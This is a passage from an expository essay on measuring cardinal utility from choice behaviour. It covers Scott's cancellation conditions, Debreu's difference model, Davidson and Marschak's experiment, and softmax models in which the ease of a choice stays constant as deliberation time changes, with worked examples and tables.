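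For a finite set, even existence is harder to guarantee than it looks. Axioms 1 to 5 and 7 to 9 are all necessary, since any ranking that comes from a utility function must satisfy them, but they are not sufficient. Imagine ten options in order of preference, which makes nine steps between neighbours. Call the top four steps p₁ to p₄ and the bottom four q₁ to q₄, numbered from the top down, and leave one step in the middle. The person makes these judgements of ease:

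- p₁ is easier than q₂
- p₂ is easier than q₄
- p₃ is easier than q₁
- p₄ is easier than q₃

Every q appears once, so the four top steps together must be larger than the four bottom steps together. But this conclusion does not follow from Axiom 9, which combines two comparisons only if the steps are neighbours on both sides. Here, no two neighbouring p's are matched with neighbouring q's. The person could therefore find the choice across the whole bottom stretch easier than the choice across the whole top stretch and still satisfy all eight axioms. If Axioms 6, 10 and 11 also held, this could not happen, because the theorem would guarantee a utility function. The richness axioms therefore help to secure the utility function's existence as well as its uniqueness.

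In 1964, Dana Scott found the condition that finite sets need. If each gap is written with the better option first, a comparison has the form u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d), which rearranges to u(a) + u(d) ≥ u(c) + u(b). Suppose the two sides are added up over a list of such comparisons, and every option appears as often on the left as on the right. The terms then cancel and the totals are equal whatever the utilities are, so none of the comparisons can be strict. Scott's *cancellation conditions* require this of every such list, whatever its length, and he proved that a finite ranking that meets them all has a utility function. The example with ten options fails on a list of five comparisons, the four between single steps and the one between the two stretches.

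The conditions form an endless series that cannot be shortened. Suppes, in *Measurement* (1972), contrasts this with the ranking of single options, where checking transitivity never requires looking at more than three options at a time. Six are enough to check transitivity of differences, but he and Scott had proved that no finite list of conditions of this kind is both necessary and sufficient for a representation by differences. As the set of options grows, Scott's conditions involve ever larger groups of them. The proof concerns signed differences, but it carries over to ease because an observer can translate a preference order and an ease ranking into signed differences and back, case by case.

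For any particular set of data, however, a linear programme can determine whether any utilities satisfy all the comparisons, because each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown utilities.

### What an experiment can test

Axioms 1 to 5 and 7 to 9 apply to all options, so a few judgements can refute them. Three flats are enough to refute Axiom 8, and six to refute Axiom 9. No finite experiment can refute the richness axioms, because they assert that further options exist. Even if none of twenty outings is halfway between hike and movie, a twenty-first might be. Luce and Suppes describe the Archimedean condition for lengths and weights as "not directly testable", and the assumptions of continuity and connectedness in Lemma 2 are similar idealisations.

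Suppes objects to existence conditions that are sufficient but not necessary, because they exclude sets of options that have a valid utility scale. For example, three options with utilities of 0, 1 and 3 fail Axiom 6, even though those numbers fit them exactly, though not uniquely. Experimenters can still support the midpoint axiom by finding midpoints in the cases they test. Suppes and Winet cite laboratory work in which people picked a tone halfway between two others, and experiments with gambles in which finding utility midpoints proved practical.

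Knoblauch and Maloney, in *MLDS*, describe software for experiments in which people see two pairs of stimuli and judge which pair has the larger gap between its members. Their main example uses eleven scatterplots with correlations from 0 to 0.98. They advise against comparisons in which one gap lies inside the other, because these can be answered correctly by someone who can put the stimuli in order but cannot compare gaps. They therefore use only gaps that do not overlap. Eleven stimuli give 330 such comparisons, which take an observer about ten to twelve minutes.

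When an experimenter asks people which of two choices was easier, they can take the same shortcut. If they know that movie ≻ museum ≻ hike, they may infer that {movie, hike} must have been the easiest choice, without recalling how hard the choices felt. Their answers would then satisfy Axiom 8 but provide no evidence about ease. This objection doesn't apply to response times, because the person is only choosing, not comparing choices.

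Axiom 9 provides a more demanding test. Knoblauch and Maloney's package includes a function, *lik6pt*, that applies it to sets of six stimuli. People don't always answer consistently when two gaps are similar in size, so we should expect a few violations even if a scale exists. The function therefore computes the probability of the person's answers, given the estimated scale and the estimated noise in her judgements.

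Such methods have had some success outside perception. In *Measuring the intensity of emotions* (2024), Reisenzein and Junge summarise their experiments in which people judged which of two differences in the intensity of a feeling was greater. The resulting scales appeared to satisfy the central axioms for measurement with an arbitrary zero and unit. This is evidence that people can compare differences between their own feelings consistently, which the ordinalists doubted. But the participants judged the differences directly, and the ease of a choice may not track such differences. Even a consistent ease ranking would not show that it does, since some other quantity could also satisfy all eleven axioms.

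Ties raise a difficulty for every reading of R. Building a ruler requires finding exactly equal gaps, but an observer can only establish that she detects no difference between them. Undetectable differences can add up, so {a,b} may seem as easy as {c,d}, and {c,d} as easy as {e,f}, while {a,b} is noticeably easier than {e,f}. Axiom 4 forbids this, so *Basic measurement theory* treats the transitivity of ties as an idealisation. If several outings all seem to be halfway between hike and movie, the 1/2 mark is uncertain, and so is every mark that depends on it.

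One remedy is to build a threshold into the axioms, so that x counts as better than y only if x's utility is higher by more than some fixed amount. This works well for rankings of single options, where three simple axioms suffice when the number of options is finite. Suppes found the results for more complicated structures hard to apply, and in 1972 he knew of no experiments that used them systematically. Most researchers instead treated inconsistency as probabilistic.

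## Choice frequencies as a measure of ease

When people choose inconsistently between the same two options, how often they choose one over the other might show how far apart the two are in value. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958), Davidson and Marschak preferred this approach to other ways of handling inconsistency. Theorists can count the odd choices as errors, or deny that the options were really the same, since a dollar now is a different option from a dollar in ten minutes. They can also treat every inconsistency as a sign of indifference, but then people would be indifferent between almost everything.

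The idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical quantities. Since Gustav Fechner's work around 1860, psychophysicists have built scales of sensation from the mistakes people make. If someone judging which of two weights is heavier makes mistakes as often with one pair as with another, psychophysicists treat the two differences in felt heaviness as equal. Davidson and Marschak quote an old adage that "equally often noticed differences are equal", with the proviso "unless noticed always or never". A utility scale built this way differs in having no physical quantity like weight to plot it against.

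Suppose a canteen offers curry, pasta and salad, two at a time. Over many lunches, a regular customer chooses curry over pasta 73% of the time, so p(curry, pasta) = 0.73. She prefers curry because this frequency is above one half. A frequency of 0.27, which is equally far from one half, would indicate that the choice was just as easy but that she preferred pasta. Choice frequencies therefore give both her preference order and the ranking of her choices by ease, provided that her consistency comes from ease.

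### The difference model of choice

On one account, she chooses inconsistently because she misjudges the options by a different amount each time. On a given day, curry seems to her worth u(a) plus an error, and pasta u(b) plus another error. She takes the pasta only if the errors favour it by more than u(a) − u(b). Large errors are rarer than small ones, so the wider the gap in utility, the less often she takes the worse option.

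If the errors behave alike for every pair of options, one function F converts any utility difference into a frequency:

p(a,b) = F(u(a) − u(b))

This is the *difference model of choice*, also known as strong or Fechnerian utility. The function F is increasing, with F(0) = 1/2, and F(x) + F(−x) = 1 because she always takes one of the two options. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) notes that the model covers every case in which the errors are independent and have the same distribution for all options. The two best-known versions are logit, in which F is the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and probit, in which F comes from the normal distribution. Daniel McFadden extended logit to choices among many options in the 1970s, and economists soon adopted it for many kinds of consumer choice, as Lenfant recounts.

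F must be *strictly* increasing, so that any widening of the gap raises the frequency. Inconsistent choices reveal strength of preference only if closeness in value causes the inconsistency. If the customer always knew what she wanted but pressed the wrong button on the ordering screen one time in twenty, she would get the better meal 95% of the time whether it was slightly better or far better. The frequencies would then reveal only her order of preference.

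### Debreu's theorem

An observer does not know F or u in advance and sees only frequencies. In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), the economist Gerard Debreu gave two conditions under which those frequencies come from a difference model:

- *Quadruple condition*: for any options a, b, c and d, p(a,b) ≥ p(c,d) exactly when p(a,c) ≥ p(b,d).
- *Solvability condition*: if p(a,b) ≥ q ≥ p(a,c), there is an option d with p(a,d) = q.

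If p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1 and both conditions hold, there is a utility function u such that p(a,b) ≥ p(c,d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

The quadruple condition restates in frequencies a step from the example of the four outings, that u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) implies u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). If c and d are the same option, the condition implies that p(a,b) is at least one half exactly when p(a,c) is at least p(b,c). An observer can therefore learn whether the customer prefers curry to pasta without offering her both, by checking which she chooses more often over salad. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this indirect comparison to recover preferences between options that were never paired in the data, and they stress that it is only as reliable as the difference model.

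Under the solvability condition, if the customer takes curry over salad 90% of the time and over pasta 73% of the time, there must also be a dish over which she takes curry 80% of the time, and likewise for every other frequency between 73% and 90%. The treats and holidays of the previous section fail this condition because no option lies between the best treat and the worst holiday.

Davidson and Marschak proved a similar theorem, and their proof connects it with Suppes and Winet's axioms. They kept the quadruple condition but replaced solvability with three richness conditions much like Suppes and Winet's. One of these conditions requires any two options a and b to have a *stochastic midpoint*, an option m with p(a,m) = p(m,b). Given the three richness conditions, the quadruple condition is enough to guarantee everything else that Suppes and Winet's theorem needs.

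In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (reprinted in 2013), Debreu derived the result from geometry. Option a is on the horizontal axis of a graph and option b is on the vertical axis, and each curve connects all the pairs that have the same frequency p(a,b). If the difference model holds and the axes are marked in units of utility, these curves are parallel diagonal lines, because moving both options up by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged. Finding a cardinal utility scale therefore means stretching the two axes until the curves become straight and parallel.

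The theorem uses only the order of the frequencies. An observer could replace every frequency by its square or its log-odds and get the same utility scale, since no comparison would change. She doesn't need to assume logit, probit or any other form for F. Once she has the scale, she can find F by plotting the frequencies against the utility differences.

The theorem can also fail for frequencies that rise with quality, as in this example adapted from Ryan (2019), *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*. Suppose that four wines, a, b, c and d, have quality scores of 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0, and that a drinker pays more attention when at least one good wine is on offer. She chooses the better of two wines with frequency 1/2 + s²(s − t)/2, where s is the higher score and t the lower. She therefore chooses a over b and c over d equally often, about 56% of the time. The quadruple condition then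 requires her to choose a over c as often as b over d, but the frequencies are 75% and about 83%.

This drinker still takes the better wine more often as its score rises and less often as the other wine's score rises, but no way of scoring the wines makes her choice frequencies depend only on the difference between the two scores. Researchers call frequencies that rise and fall with the scores in this way *scalable*. Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, shows that any increasing transformation of the utilities fits scalable frequencies equally well. Without the quadruple condition, choice frequencies may therefore yield only ordinal utility, however precisely an observer measures them.

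### An example with three meals

With only a few options, the order of the frequencies does not determine the scale. Suppose the customer takes curry (a) over pasta (b) 73% of the time and pasta over salad (c) 88% of the time. The order shows only that the gap between pasta and salad is larger than the gap between curry and pasta. An observer who wants to say how much larger has to assume a form for F and work backwards from each frequency to a difference.

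With logit, the utility difference is the log-odds. For curry and pasta it is ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.99, and for pasta and salad it is ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99, which is 2.00 times as large before rounding. The gap between curry and salad is the sum, 2.99, so she should choose curry over salad with frequency 1/(1 + e^(−2.99)), or about 0.95. The table repeats the calculation for probit and for the Cauchy distribution, in which very large errors are much more common. The last column is for a fourth meal, m, halfway between pasta and salad.

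| Assumed errors | Curry minus pasta | Pasta minus salad | Ratio of the gaps | Predicted p(a,c) | Predicted p(b,m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Probit | 0.61 | 1.17 | 1.92 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Cauchy | 0.88 | 2.53 | 2.86 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

The units differ from row to row, so only the ratios are comparable. Logit and probit nearly agree, but the Cauchy distribution makes the larger gap almost three times the smaller one, from the same two frequencies. Observing the customer's choices between curry and salad would help to rule out the Cauchy distribution. Separating logit from probit this way would be much harder, because even an observer who knew the other two frequencies exactly would need more than a thousand lunches to tell 0.952 from 0.963 with reasonable confidence.

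A longer menu makes such assumptions unnecessary. Suppose it includes a risotto, and the customer chooses pasta over risotto exactly as often as she chooses risotto over salad. Risotto is then halfway between pasta and salad, whatever the form of F. If she chooses pasta over risotto 73% of the time, the gap between those two equals the gap between curry and pasta, so the gap between pasta and salad is exactly twice the gap between curry and pasta. If she does so only 72% of the time, it is less than twice as large. Further midpoints would narrow down the ratio, as they did for the museum in the previous section.

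Researchers rarely have so many options or such patient subjects. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) reports that difference models remain the most widely used tool for estimating risk attitudes from inconsistent choices, and that the analyst normally chooses the forms of both utility and error. The paper shows that common forms have odd consequences when stakes change. Suppose two people choose between a safe and a risky gamble. For an amount of money x, one has the utility function −1/x and the other, who is less risk-averse, has √x. Logit fits both, and they choose the safe gamble 82% and 65% of the time, respectively. Tripling every amount divides the first person's utility differences by three but multiplies the second person's by about 1.7. If the size of their errors stays the same, they will now choose the safe gamble 62% and 74% of the time, so the more risk-averse person will choose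 the risky gamble more often than the other. *Risk Aversion Reversals* finds that estimating the error distribution from the data, instead of assuming one, does not remove the problem. An observer who uses choice frequencies to compare utility gaps at small and large stakes must assume that errors are the same size at both.

### Davidson and Marschak's experiment

Davidson and Marschak tested whether real choices meet the requirements of a difference model. Their subjects were 17 students, 6 women and 11 men, from an elementary logic class at Stanford. Each student came to three sessions over several days and made 319 choices between two gambles with small amounts of money. One choice was between an even chance of losing 6 cents or winning 24 and an even chance of winning 5 cents or 13. To settle a gamble, the student rolled a die with one nonsense syllable on three faces and another on the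 other three. Earlier experiments had found that people don't favour one such syllable over the other. Each student began with $2.00 in chips and played out 107 of the chosen gambles, without knowing in advance which would count.

The obvious method would have been to repeat each choice many times and estimate its frequency. Davidson and Marschak tried this in a pilot study, but the subjects almost always repeated their earlier choice, so nearly every frequency came out as 0 or 1. The two gambles in each pair were worth the same on average, and remarks by the subjects suggested that they simply remembered what they had said before. In the main experiment, no student therefore saw the same pair twice. This rules out estimating any single frequency, and Davidson and Marschak did not test the quadruple condition directly. They tested two of its consequences:

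- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: if p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both at least one half, so is p(a,c).
- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: under the same conditions, p(a,c) is at least as large as the larger of p(a,b) and p(b,c).

The strong condition is the probabilistic version of the requirement that a gap be no larger than any gap that contains it. For three options, the condition is also enough to guarantee that a utility function exists, but not that it is unique.

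Single choices provide evidence about these conditions because they can form cycles, in which someone takes a over b, b over c and c over a. A difference model allows for errors, so a cycle does not refute it, but cycles should be rare. Three choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a student who chose at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Davidson and Marschak calculated an expected rate of 18.75% if weak transitivity holds and 13.75% if strong transitivity holds. For both figures, they assumed that every combination of frequencies consistent with the condition was equally likely, which they admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

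Each student faced 76 triples of gambles and produced 7.9 cycles on average, or 10.4%, against the 19 expected from random choice. Another 76 triples tested transitivity for differences in utility, which Davidson and Marschak inferred from gambles by the expected-utility method described earlier. For example, preferring −6 or 24 cents to 5 or 13 implies that the step from 13 to 24 is worth more than the step from −6 to 5. These comparisons can also form cycles, and the students averaged 8.1, or 10.7%. In their discussion, Davidson and Marschak mistake these percentages for numbers of cycles and conclude that they match the 10.45 cycles predicted by strong transitivity. Their table shows that the students produced fewer cycles than predicted.

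By Davidson and Marschak's decision rules, all 17 students satisfied weak transitivity and 15 satisfied strong transitivity, in both kinds of test. These results for individuals are not very secure, since the rule for weak transitivity had a 24% chance of error and the rule for strong transitivity a 10% chance. The results for the whole group are much stronger. Davidson and Marschak also used each student's first two choices in a triple to predict the third, in cases where one answer would complete a cycle. Predicting that she would avoid the cycle was right 81.6% of the time. Predicting that she would take the gamble with the higher average payoff was right 72.2% of the time, and predicting from her general taste for large or small spreads was right 69.0%.

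The most direct evidence for the psychophysical idea is that students were less consistent when the gambles were close in monetary value, as expected if closeness causes errors. In triples where no two paired gambles differed by more than half a cent in average payoff, about 20% of observations (76 of 374) were cycles, compared with about 9% (196 of 2,210) in the remaining triples.

None of this shows that frequencies depend on utility *differences*. Someone with a fixed order of preference who never made an error would produce no cycles, and her choices would not show how strong her preferences were. Ryan's 2016 paper also proves that, for any countable set of options, strong stochastic transitivity is equivalent to a form of scalability, which fixes utility only up to an increasing transformation. The tests of utility differences do go beyond order, but they use expected utility rather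 than choice frequencies to do so.

Later experiments cast further doubt on the difference model. In 1998, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden tested it in combination with expected utility. Together, the two hypotheses predict that if two gambles share a component, such as an even chance of the same prize, replacing that prize in both will not change how often people choose one over the other. This prediction clearly failed, but either hypothesis could be at fault. Ryan proposes a way to separate them. A person chooses between a and a gamble that gives a with probability 3/4 and b with probability 1/4. She also chooses between b and a gamble that gives b with probability 3/4 and a with probability 1/4. Both utility gaps are a quarter of the gap between a and b, so her two choices should be equally consistent. If they are, but the prediction that Loomes and Sugden tested still fails, then expected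 utility is at fault and the difference model can be kept.

Pan, in *Empirical tests of stochastic binary choice models*, reports a less favourable result. In an experiment with repeated choices between pairs of gambles, the data refuted the difference model but supported a scalable one, in which frequencies depend on the two expected utilities but not simply on the difference between them. If this result holds beyond gambles, choice frequencies still measure something systematic about preference, but they do not give a cardinal scale. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, describe cases in which even strong transitivity fails, many of which depend on how similar the options are.

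### From frequency to ease

Even if choice frequencies fit the difference model perfectly, it would still be unclear whether the resulting numbers measure strength of preference. Baccelli and Mongin raise the same objection here as they do to gambles, since Debreu's conditions do not mention strength of preference either. They also find it strange to attribute finely graded strengths of preference to people who either have no stable preferences or fail to act on them. This second objection seems too strong. If a difference model holds, ranking a above b whenever p(a,b) exceeds one half gives a complete and transitive order, so the person's choices have at least that much structure. But inferring strength of preference from choice frequencies also assumes that people choose inconsistently because the options are close and the choice is therefore hard. This is an empirical claim, and it could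 be false in several ways.

The simplest problem arises when choice frequencies are 0 or 1. Everyone takes 6 cents over 5 cents and $5,000 over nothing. Both frequencies are 1, so the difference model treats the two gaps in utility as equal, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd". *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives an example from the training of AI systems on human judgements. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The two frequencies hardly differ, though far more is at stake in the medical case.

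This is partly a problem of measurement. Someone whose true frequency is 0.95 has a 36% chance of choosing the better option 20 times out of 20, and would then look the same as someone whose true frequency is 0.999. Under logit, the second person's utility gap is more than twice as large. An observer can avoid such extremes by measuring a large gap in small steps. Suppose there is a chain of meals from best to worst, and the customer chooses each meal over the next one 75% of the time. The steps are then equal, and the observer only has to count them. She can also make people less consistent, for instance by giving them less time to decide.

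But some choices are certain for reasons unrelated to the size of the gap. A person always takes six cents over five because six is plainly more of the same thing, which she can see without consulting her tastes. She may care far more about having curry instead of pasta than about the extra cent, yet take the curry only 73% of the time. The frequencies then put the two gaps in the wrong order. Chains don't help, because each extra cent also produces a certain choice. Davidson and Marschak suggested restricting the theorem to frequencies strictly between 0 and 1, but they did not work out the mathematics and suspected that it might not be trivial. In their experiment, they paired only gambles that were close in value and left out pairs in which one gamble was better whatever the die showed. Ryan likewise leaves out pairs in which one option plainly dominates, fits the model to the rest, and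 uses the fitted utilities to infer what the frequency for an omitted pair would have been. This repair is reasonable, but anyone who uses it accepts that an easy choice need not involve a large gap.

Choice frequencies can also be a misleading measure of ease when tastes change. Suppose a customer always wants curry on cold days and salad on warm ones, and never hesitates. Each choice is easy and reflects a strong preference. But if 55% of days are cold, she chooses curry 55% of the time, and an observer who reads frequencies as ease would wrongly conclude that the choice is hard and the meals are almost equally good. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) contrasts models in which utility is fixed and errors vary with models in which the utility function varies.

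Pooling the choices of different people creates the same problem. Suppose three customers never make errors. The first ranks curry above pasta above salad, the second pasta above salad above curry, and the third salad above curry above pasta. Together, they choose curry over pasta, pasta over salad and salad over curry, each by two to one. The pooled frequencies violate even weak stochastic transitivity, although each customer is consistent.

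Studying one person at a time avoids pooling. To deal with changing tastes, an observer can describe the options more finely, so that curry on a cold day and curry on a warm day count as different meals, or collect all the choices within an hour. But if the descriptions are too fine, no choice occurs twice and there are no frequencies to measure. Repeating choices too soon lets people remember their answers, as they did in Davidson and Marschak's pilot study. Their main experiment spread the choices over several days, but behaviour still changed, with the rate of cycles falling from 13.4% in the first session to 7.4% in the third.

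Changing tastes do not always distort the utility scale. Suppose the utility the customer actually gets from each meal varies from day to day around a fixed average, and the variation has the same distribution for every meal. Mathematically, this is the error model with "error" replaced by "today's taste". Frequencies still rise with the difference in average utility, and the observer can still recover a cardinal scale. But she could not infer from a frequency near one half that the customer had found the choice hard. Frequencies alone cannot distinguish error from changing tastes, so she would need other evidence, such as hesitation.

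Finally, people may randomise on purpose. Someone may alternate between two lunches because she likes variety, or divide her choices between two gambles as a hedge. Economists call this *deliberate randomisation*. It need not break the link with utility differences. Suppose that she chooses the frequency p itself, so as to maximise

p·u(a) + (1 − p)·u(b) − c(p)

where c(p) is her dislike of taking the same option too often. At the best p, a small increase in p gains her as much as it costs, so u(a) − u(b) equals the slope of c at p. If c gets steeper as p rises, a larger utility difference means a higher frequency, just as in the difference model. For one standard choice of c, p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the slope is the log-odds of p and the result is exactly logit. *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (2023) derives a difference model in this way for choices between two options. In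 that model, the curve F also depends on a limit set by social norms, so frequencies are comparable only between pairs with the same limit. A taste for variety has a similar effect if someone wants it in her lunches but not in her choice of doctor.

It is still an open question how much of people's inconsistency is deliberate, though Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, attributes only a small share of the mixtures people choose to a liking for mixtures as such or to an inability to compare the options. When inconsistency is deliberate, an observer may be able to infer strength of preference from choice frequencies without learning how easy the choices were. For example, a customer who has decided to eat curry about three days in four may find every lunch easy to choose.

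## Ease that stays constant as deliberation time changes

If someone chooses inconsistently because a choice is hard, more time to think should change how often she takes each option. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues build a theory of cardinal utility on such changes. In their theory, a person has fixed utilities but does not fully know them when she starts to choose. She gets noisy information about them by examining the options and searching her memory. An observer offers her a and b many times, giving her t seconds to decide each time, and records the frequency pₜ(a,b) with which she chooses a. The observer then does the same with other deadlines.

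### Why the time must be limited

In the earlier QR code example, someone earns a euro for each black square in the code she picks. With unlimited time to count, she reveals only her order of preference. If she has no time to look, she can't tell the codes apart, so she picks at random, or perhaps takes whichever code is on the left, and reveals nothing about her preferences.

With limited time, she can check a random sample of squares from each of two codes, where the same square may come up more than once. Suppose she takes the code with more black squares in its sample and tosses a coin to break ties. The table shows how often she would take the code with 248 black squares over one with 229 and over one with 242.

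| Squares sampled from each code | 248 against 229 | 248 against 242 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 55% | 51% |
| 100 | 73% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 73% |
| Unlimited time to count | 100% | 100% |

Only the three middle rows show that one gap is wider than the other. People stay in this middle range longer than one might expect. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues report that three research assistants who had ten minutes to count the squares reached three different sets of totals.

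### Weight of evidence

People often favour an option before they have thought about it. For example, a shopper sees price and brand at a glance but needs time to read the list of ingredients. Suppose she is choosing between two yoghurts, b and c, and c is the brand she grew up with. She chooses b in only 27% of cases when she has no time to read the labels, and in 50% when she has five seconds. Under the difference model of the previous section, 50% would mean that she likes the two equally. But reading has moved her towards b, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues infer her preference from this change.

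They measure it by the change in log-odds, which they call the *weight of evidence*:

wₜ(a,b) = ln[pₜ(a,b)/pₜ(b,a)] − ln[p₀(a,b)/p₀(b,a)]

Here p₀ is the frequency with no deliberation. For the yoghurts, the log-odds of b over c rise from −1 to 0, so the weight of evidence for b is 1. The weights at a given deadline reveal all three rankings:

- She prefers a to b if wₜ(a,b) > 0.
- She prefers a to b more strongly than c to d if wₜ(a,b) > wₜ(c,d).
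- The choice {a,b} is easier than {c,d} if |wₜ(a,b)| > |wₜ(c,d)|.

The ease of a choice is therefore the size of the change in log-odds, whichever option the change favours. This differs from the everyday meaning of "easy". Suppose the friend who immediately chose a movie over hiking would make that choice 97% of the time with no deliberation and 98% with ten seconds. The weight of evidence is only 0.4, so the choice counts as fairly hard, although she hardly ever hesitates. In this theory, whatever a person remembers or perceives immediately belongs to her *initial bias*, and ease measures only what she learns afterwards, so the definition suits unfamiliar options better than familiar favourites.

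### How the Choice Axiom fixes a scale at each deadline

For any single deadline, the theory relies on the *Choice Axiom*, which Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. The axiom concerns a menu A and a smaller menu B taken from it. For any option a in B, the probability of choosing a from A must equal the probability that the choice from A falls within B, multiplied by the probability of choosing a from B alone. In other words, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. If a customer takes pasta twice as often as salad when the canteen offers only those two, she must also take pasta twice as often as salad when curry is available.

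The axiom makes log-odds add up. On a menu of a, b and c, the odds of a to c are the odds of a to b multiplied by the odds of b to c. Under the axiom, these are also the odds when she faces the options two at a time. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-odds of a over c equal the log-odds of a over b plus those of b over c. An observer can then use each option's log-odds against one reference option as its position on a scale. Luce proved that if every option has some chance of being chosen, the axiom holds exactly when there is a function vₜ such that

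pₜ(a,A) = exp(vₜ(a)) / Σ exp(vₜ(b)),

where the sum runs over all options b in the menu. The function is unique except for an added constant.

For two options, the Choice Axiom implies the logit model. An observer therefore no longer has to assume logit or search for many midpoints, as in the previous section, to measure one utility gap against another. Subtracting the scale for no deliberation, v₀, from the scale for deadline t, vₜ, gives uₜ = vₜ − v₀, and the weight of evidence wₜ(a,b) is uₜ(a) − uₜ(b). This gives the observer a cardinal scale for each deadline, but the assumptions so far don't guarantee that the scales for five and fifteen seconds agree.

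### The consistency axioms and the softmax theorem

Two axioms bring the scales into line. Both concern a deadline t and a longer deadline s.

- *Preference Consistency*: if she prefers a to b at t, she prefers a to b at s.
- *Ease Consistency*: if {a,b} is not easier than {c,d} at t, it is not easier at s. In symbols, |wₜ(a,b)| ≤ |wₜ(c,d)| implies |wₛ(a,b)| ≤ |wₛ(c,d)|.

Under Ease Consistency, two choices may both become much easier as the person deliberates, but their order by ease must stay the same. Ties must also last, because if two choices are equally easy at time t, neither is easier than the other, and this must remain true at other times.

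An early version of the paper states the formula with strict inequalities, but its proof needs weak ones, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use in the published version. The difference matters if someone learns nothing about any option in the first second and a great deal by the tenth. After one second, every weight of evidence is zero and all choices are tied. Only the strict formula allows these ties to break later. A test of the axiom therefore needs deadlines long enough for people to learn something.

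A single axiom, *Intensity Consistency*, can replace these two axioms. It requires wₜ(a,b) > wₜ(c,d) exactly when wₛ(a,b) > wₛ(c,d), so strengths of preference have the same order at both deadlines. This equivalence reflects the earlier result that order and ease together carry the same information as strength of preference.

The main theorem assumes that the options form a connected space. It states that the following are equivalent:

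1. At every deadline, all frequencies are positive, satisfy the Choice Axiom and vary continuously with the options, and Intensity Consistency holds.
2. The frequencies meet the same conditions at every deadline, and Preference Consistency and Ease Consistency hold.
3. There are a continuous utility function u, a continuous initial bias α and a positive noise level λ(t) such that

pₜ(a,A) = exp(u(a)/λ(t) + α(a)) / Σ exp(u(b)/λ(t) + α(b)).

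This choice rule is called *softmax*. The log-odds of choosing a over b are (u(a) − u(b))/λ(t) + α(a) − α(b). With no deliberation the noise is infinite, so only the bias affects the choice. The utility function is unique except for its zero and unit, and the bias is unique except for an added constant. Choosing a unit of utility also fixes the noise levels, unless the choice frequencies never change with time, in which case all options have the same utility.

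The theorem does not require noise to fall as the deadline lengthens. Doctors under severe time pressure seem to make fewer mistakes when they have more time, but very long deadlines leave room for procrastination and fatigue. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that noise never rises with more time if and only if more time never makes people choose the better option less often. They also simulate snack choices, using a drift-diffusion model with parameters derived from laboratory estimates. The noise level is 1.18 for a four-second deadline and 0.69 for a twelve-second one. Someone with no initial bias would choose a snack that is better by one unit of utility 70% of the time with four seconds and 81% with twelve.

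### How the proof makes the scales agree

At each deadline t, uₜ represents both the person's preference order and her ease ranking. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove in Corollary 19 that if these rankings satisfy both consistency axioms, then uₛ = κuₜ + ξ with κ positive. The axioms state only what rankings at the shorter deadline imply about rankings at the longer one, so the proof first has to show that the rankings are identical at both deadlines.

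Suppose she is indifferent between two holidays, a and b, at deadline t but prefers a at the later deadline s. Because the options are connected, there is a holiday c whose utility at s is a third of the way up from b to a. At s, {a,c} is easier than {b,c} because its utility gap is twice as large. But a and b had the same utility at t, so the two choices were equally easy then. This violates Ease Consistency, so if she is indifferent at t, she must also be indifferent at s, and her preference order is the same at both deadlines.

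Now suppose that {a,b} is easier than {c,d} at t, but that the two are equally easy at s. For some option x between a and b, {a,x} is as easy as {c,d} at t. At s, x is still between a and b, so {a,x} is harder than {a,b} and therefore harder than {c,d}. So {a,x} and {c,d} are equally easy at t but not at s, which again violates Ease Consistency.

The two deadlines therefore give the same preference order and the same ease ranking. As an earlier section explained, these rankings determine utility on a connected space except for its zero and unit, so the two utility scales are positive affine transformations of each other. Both scales assign zero to the same reference option, so one is a multiple of the other, and the multiple is the ratio of the noise levels.

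### An example with three yoghurts

The shopper now has a third yoghurt, a, to choose from, and a, b and c have utilities of 3, 1 and 0. Her attachment to c gives it an initial bias of 1, while the others have a bias of 0. The noise level is 1 when she has five seconds to choose and 1/2 when she has fifteen. The percentages in the table show how often she takes the yoghurt named first.

| Choice | No deliberation | 5 seconds | 15 seconds | Weight at 5 seconds | Weight at 15 seconds |
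|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | 50% | 88% | 98% | 2 | 4 |
| b or c | 27% | 50% | 73% | 1 | 2 |
| a or c | 27% | 88% | 99% | 3 | 6 |

The five-second frequencies alone would suggest that b and c are equally good and that a is better than both by the same amount. The weights of evidence remove the effect of habit and recover the utility gaps of 2, 1 and 3. At fifteen seconds every weight has doubled, so both consistency axioms hold.

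Suppose instead that the log-odds of a over b were 1 at fifteen seconds, not 4. Log-odds add, so the weight for a over c would be 1 + 2 = 3. She would still prefer a to b and b to c. But {a,b}, which was easier than {b,c} at five seconds, with weights of 2 and 1, would now be harder, with weights of 1 and 2. Ease Consistency would fail even though no preference had changed. The scale would be 3, 1, 0 at five seconds and 3, 2, 0 at fifteen, and no change of zero or unit turns the first into the second.

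### Recovering utility from the data

An observer who does not know the utilities can calculate them from the weights. Proposition 6 in Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues starts from two options that deliberation separates, such as a and c. Setting c to 0 and a to 1, it gives

- utility: u(x) = wₜ(x,c)/wₜ(a,c)
- noise: λ(t) = 1/wₜ(a,c)
- initial bias: α(x) = the log-odds of x over c with no deliberation.

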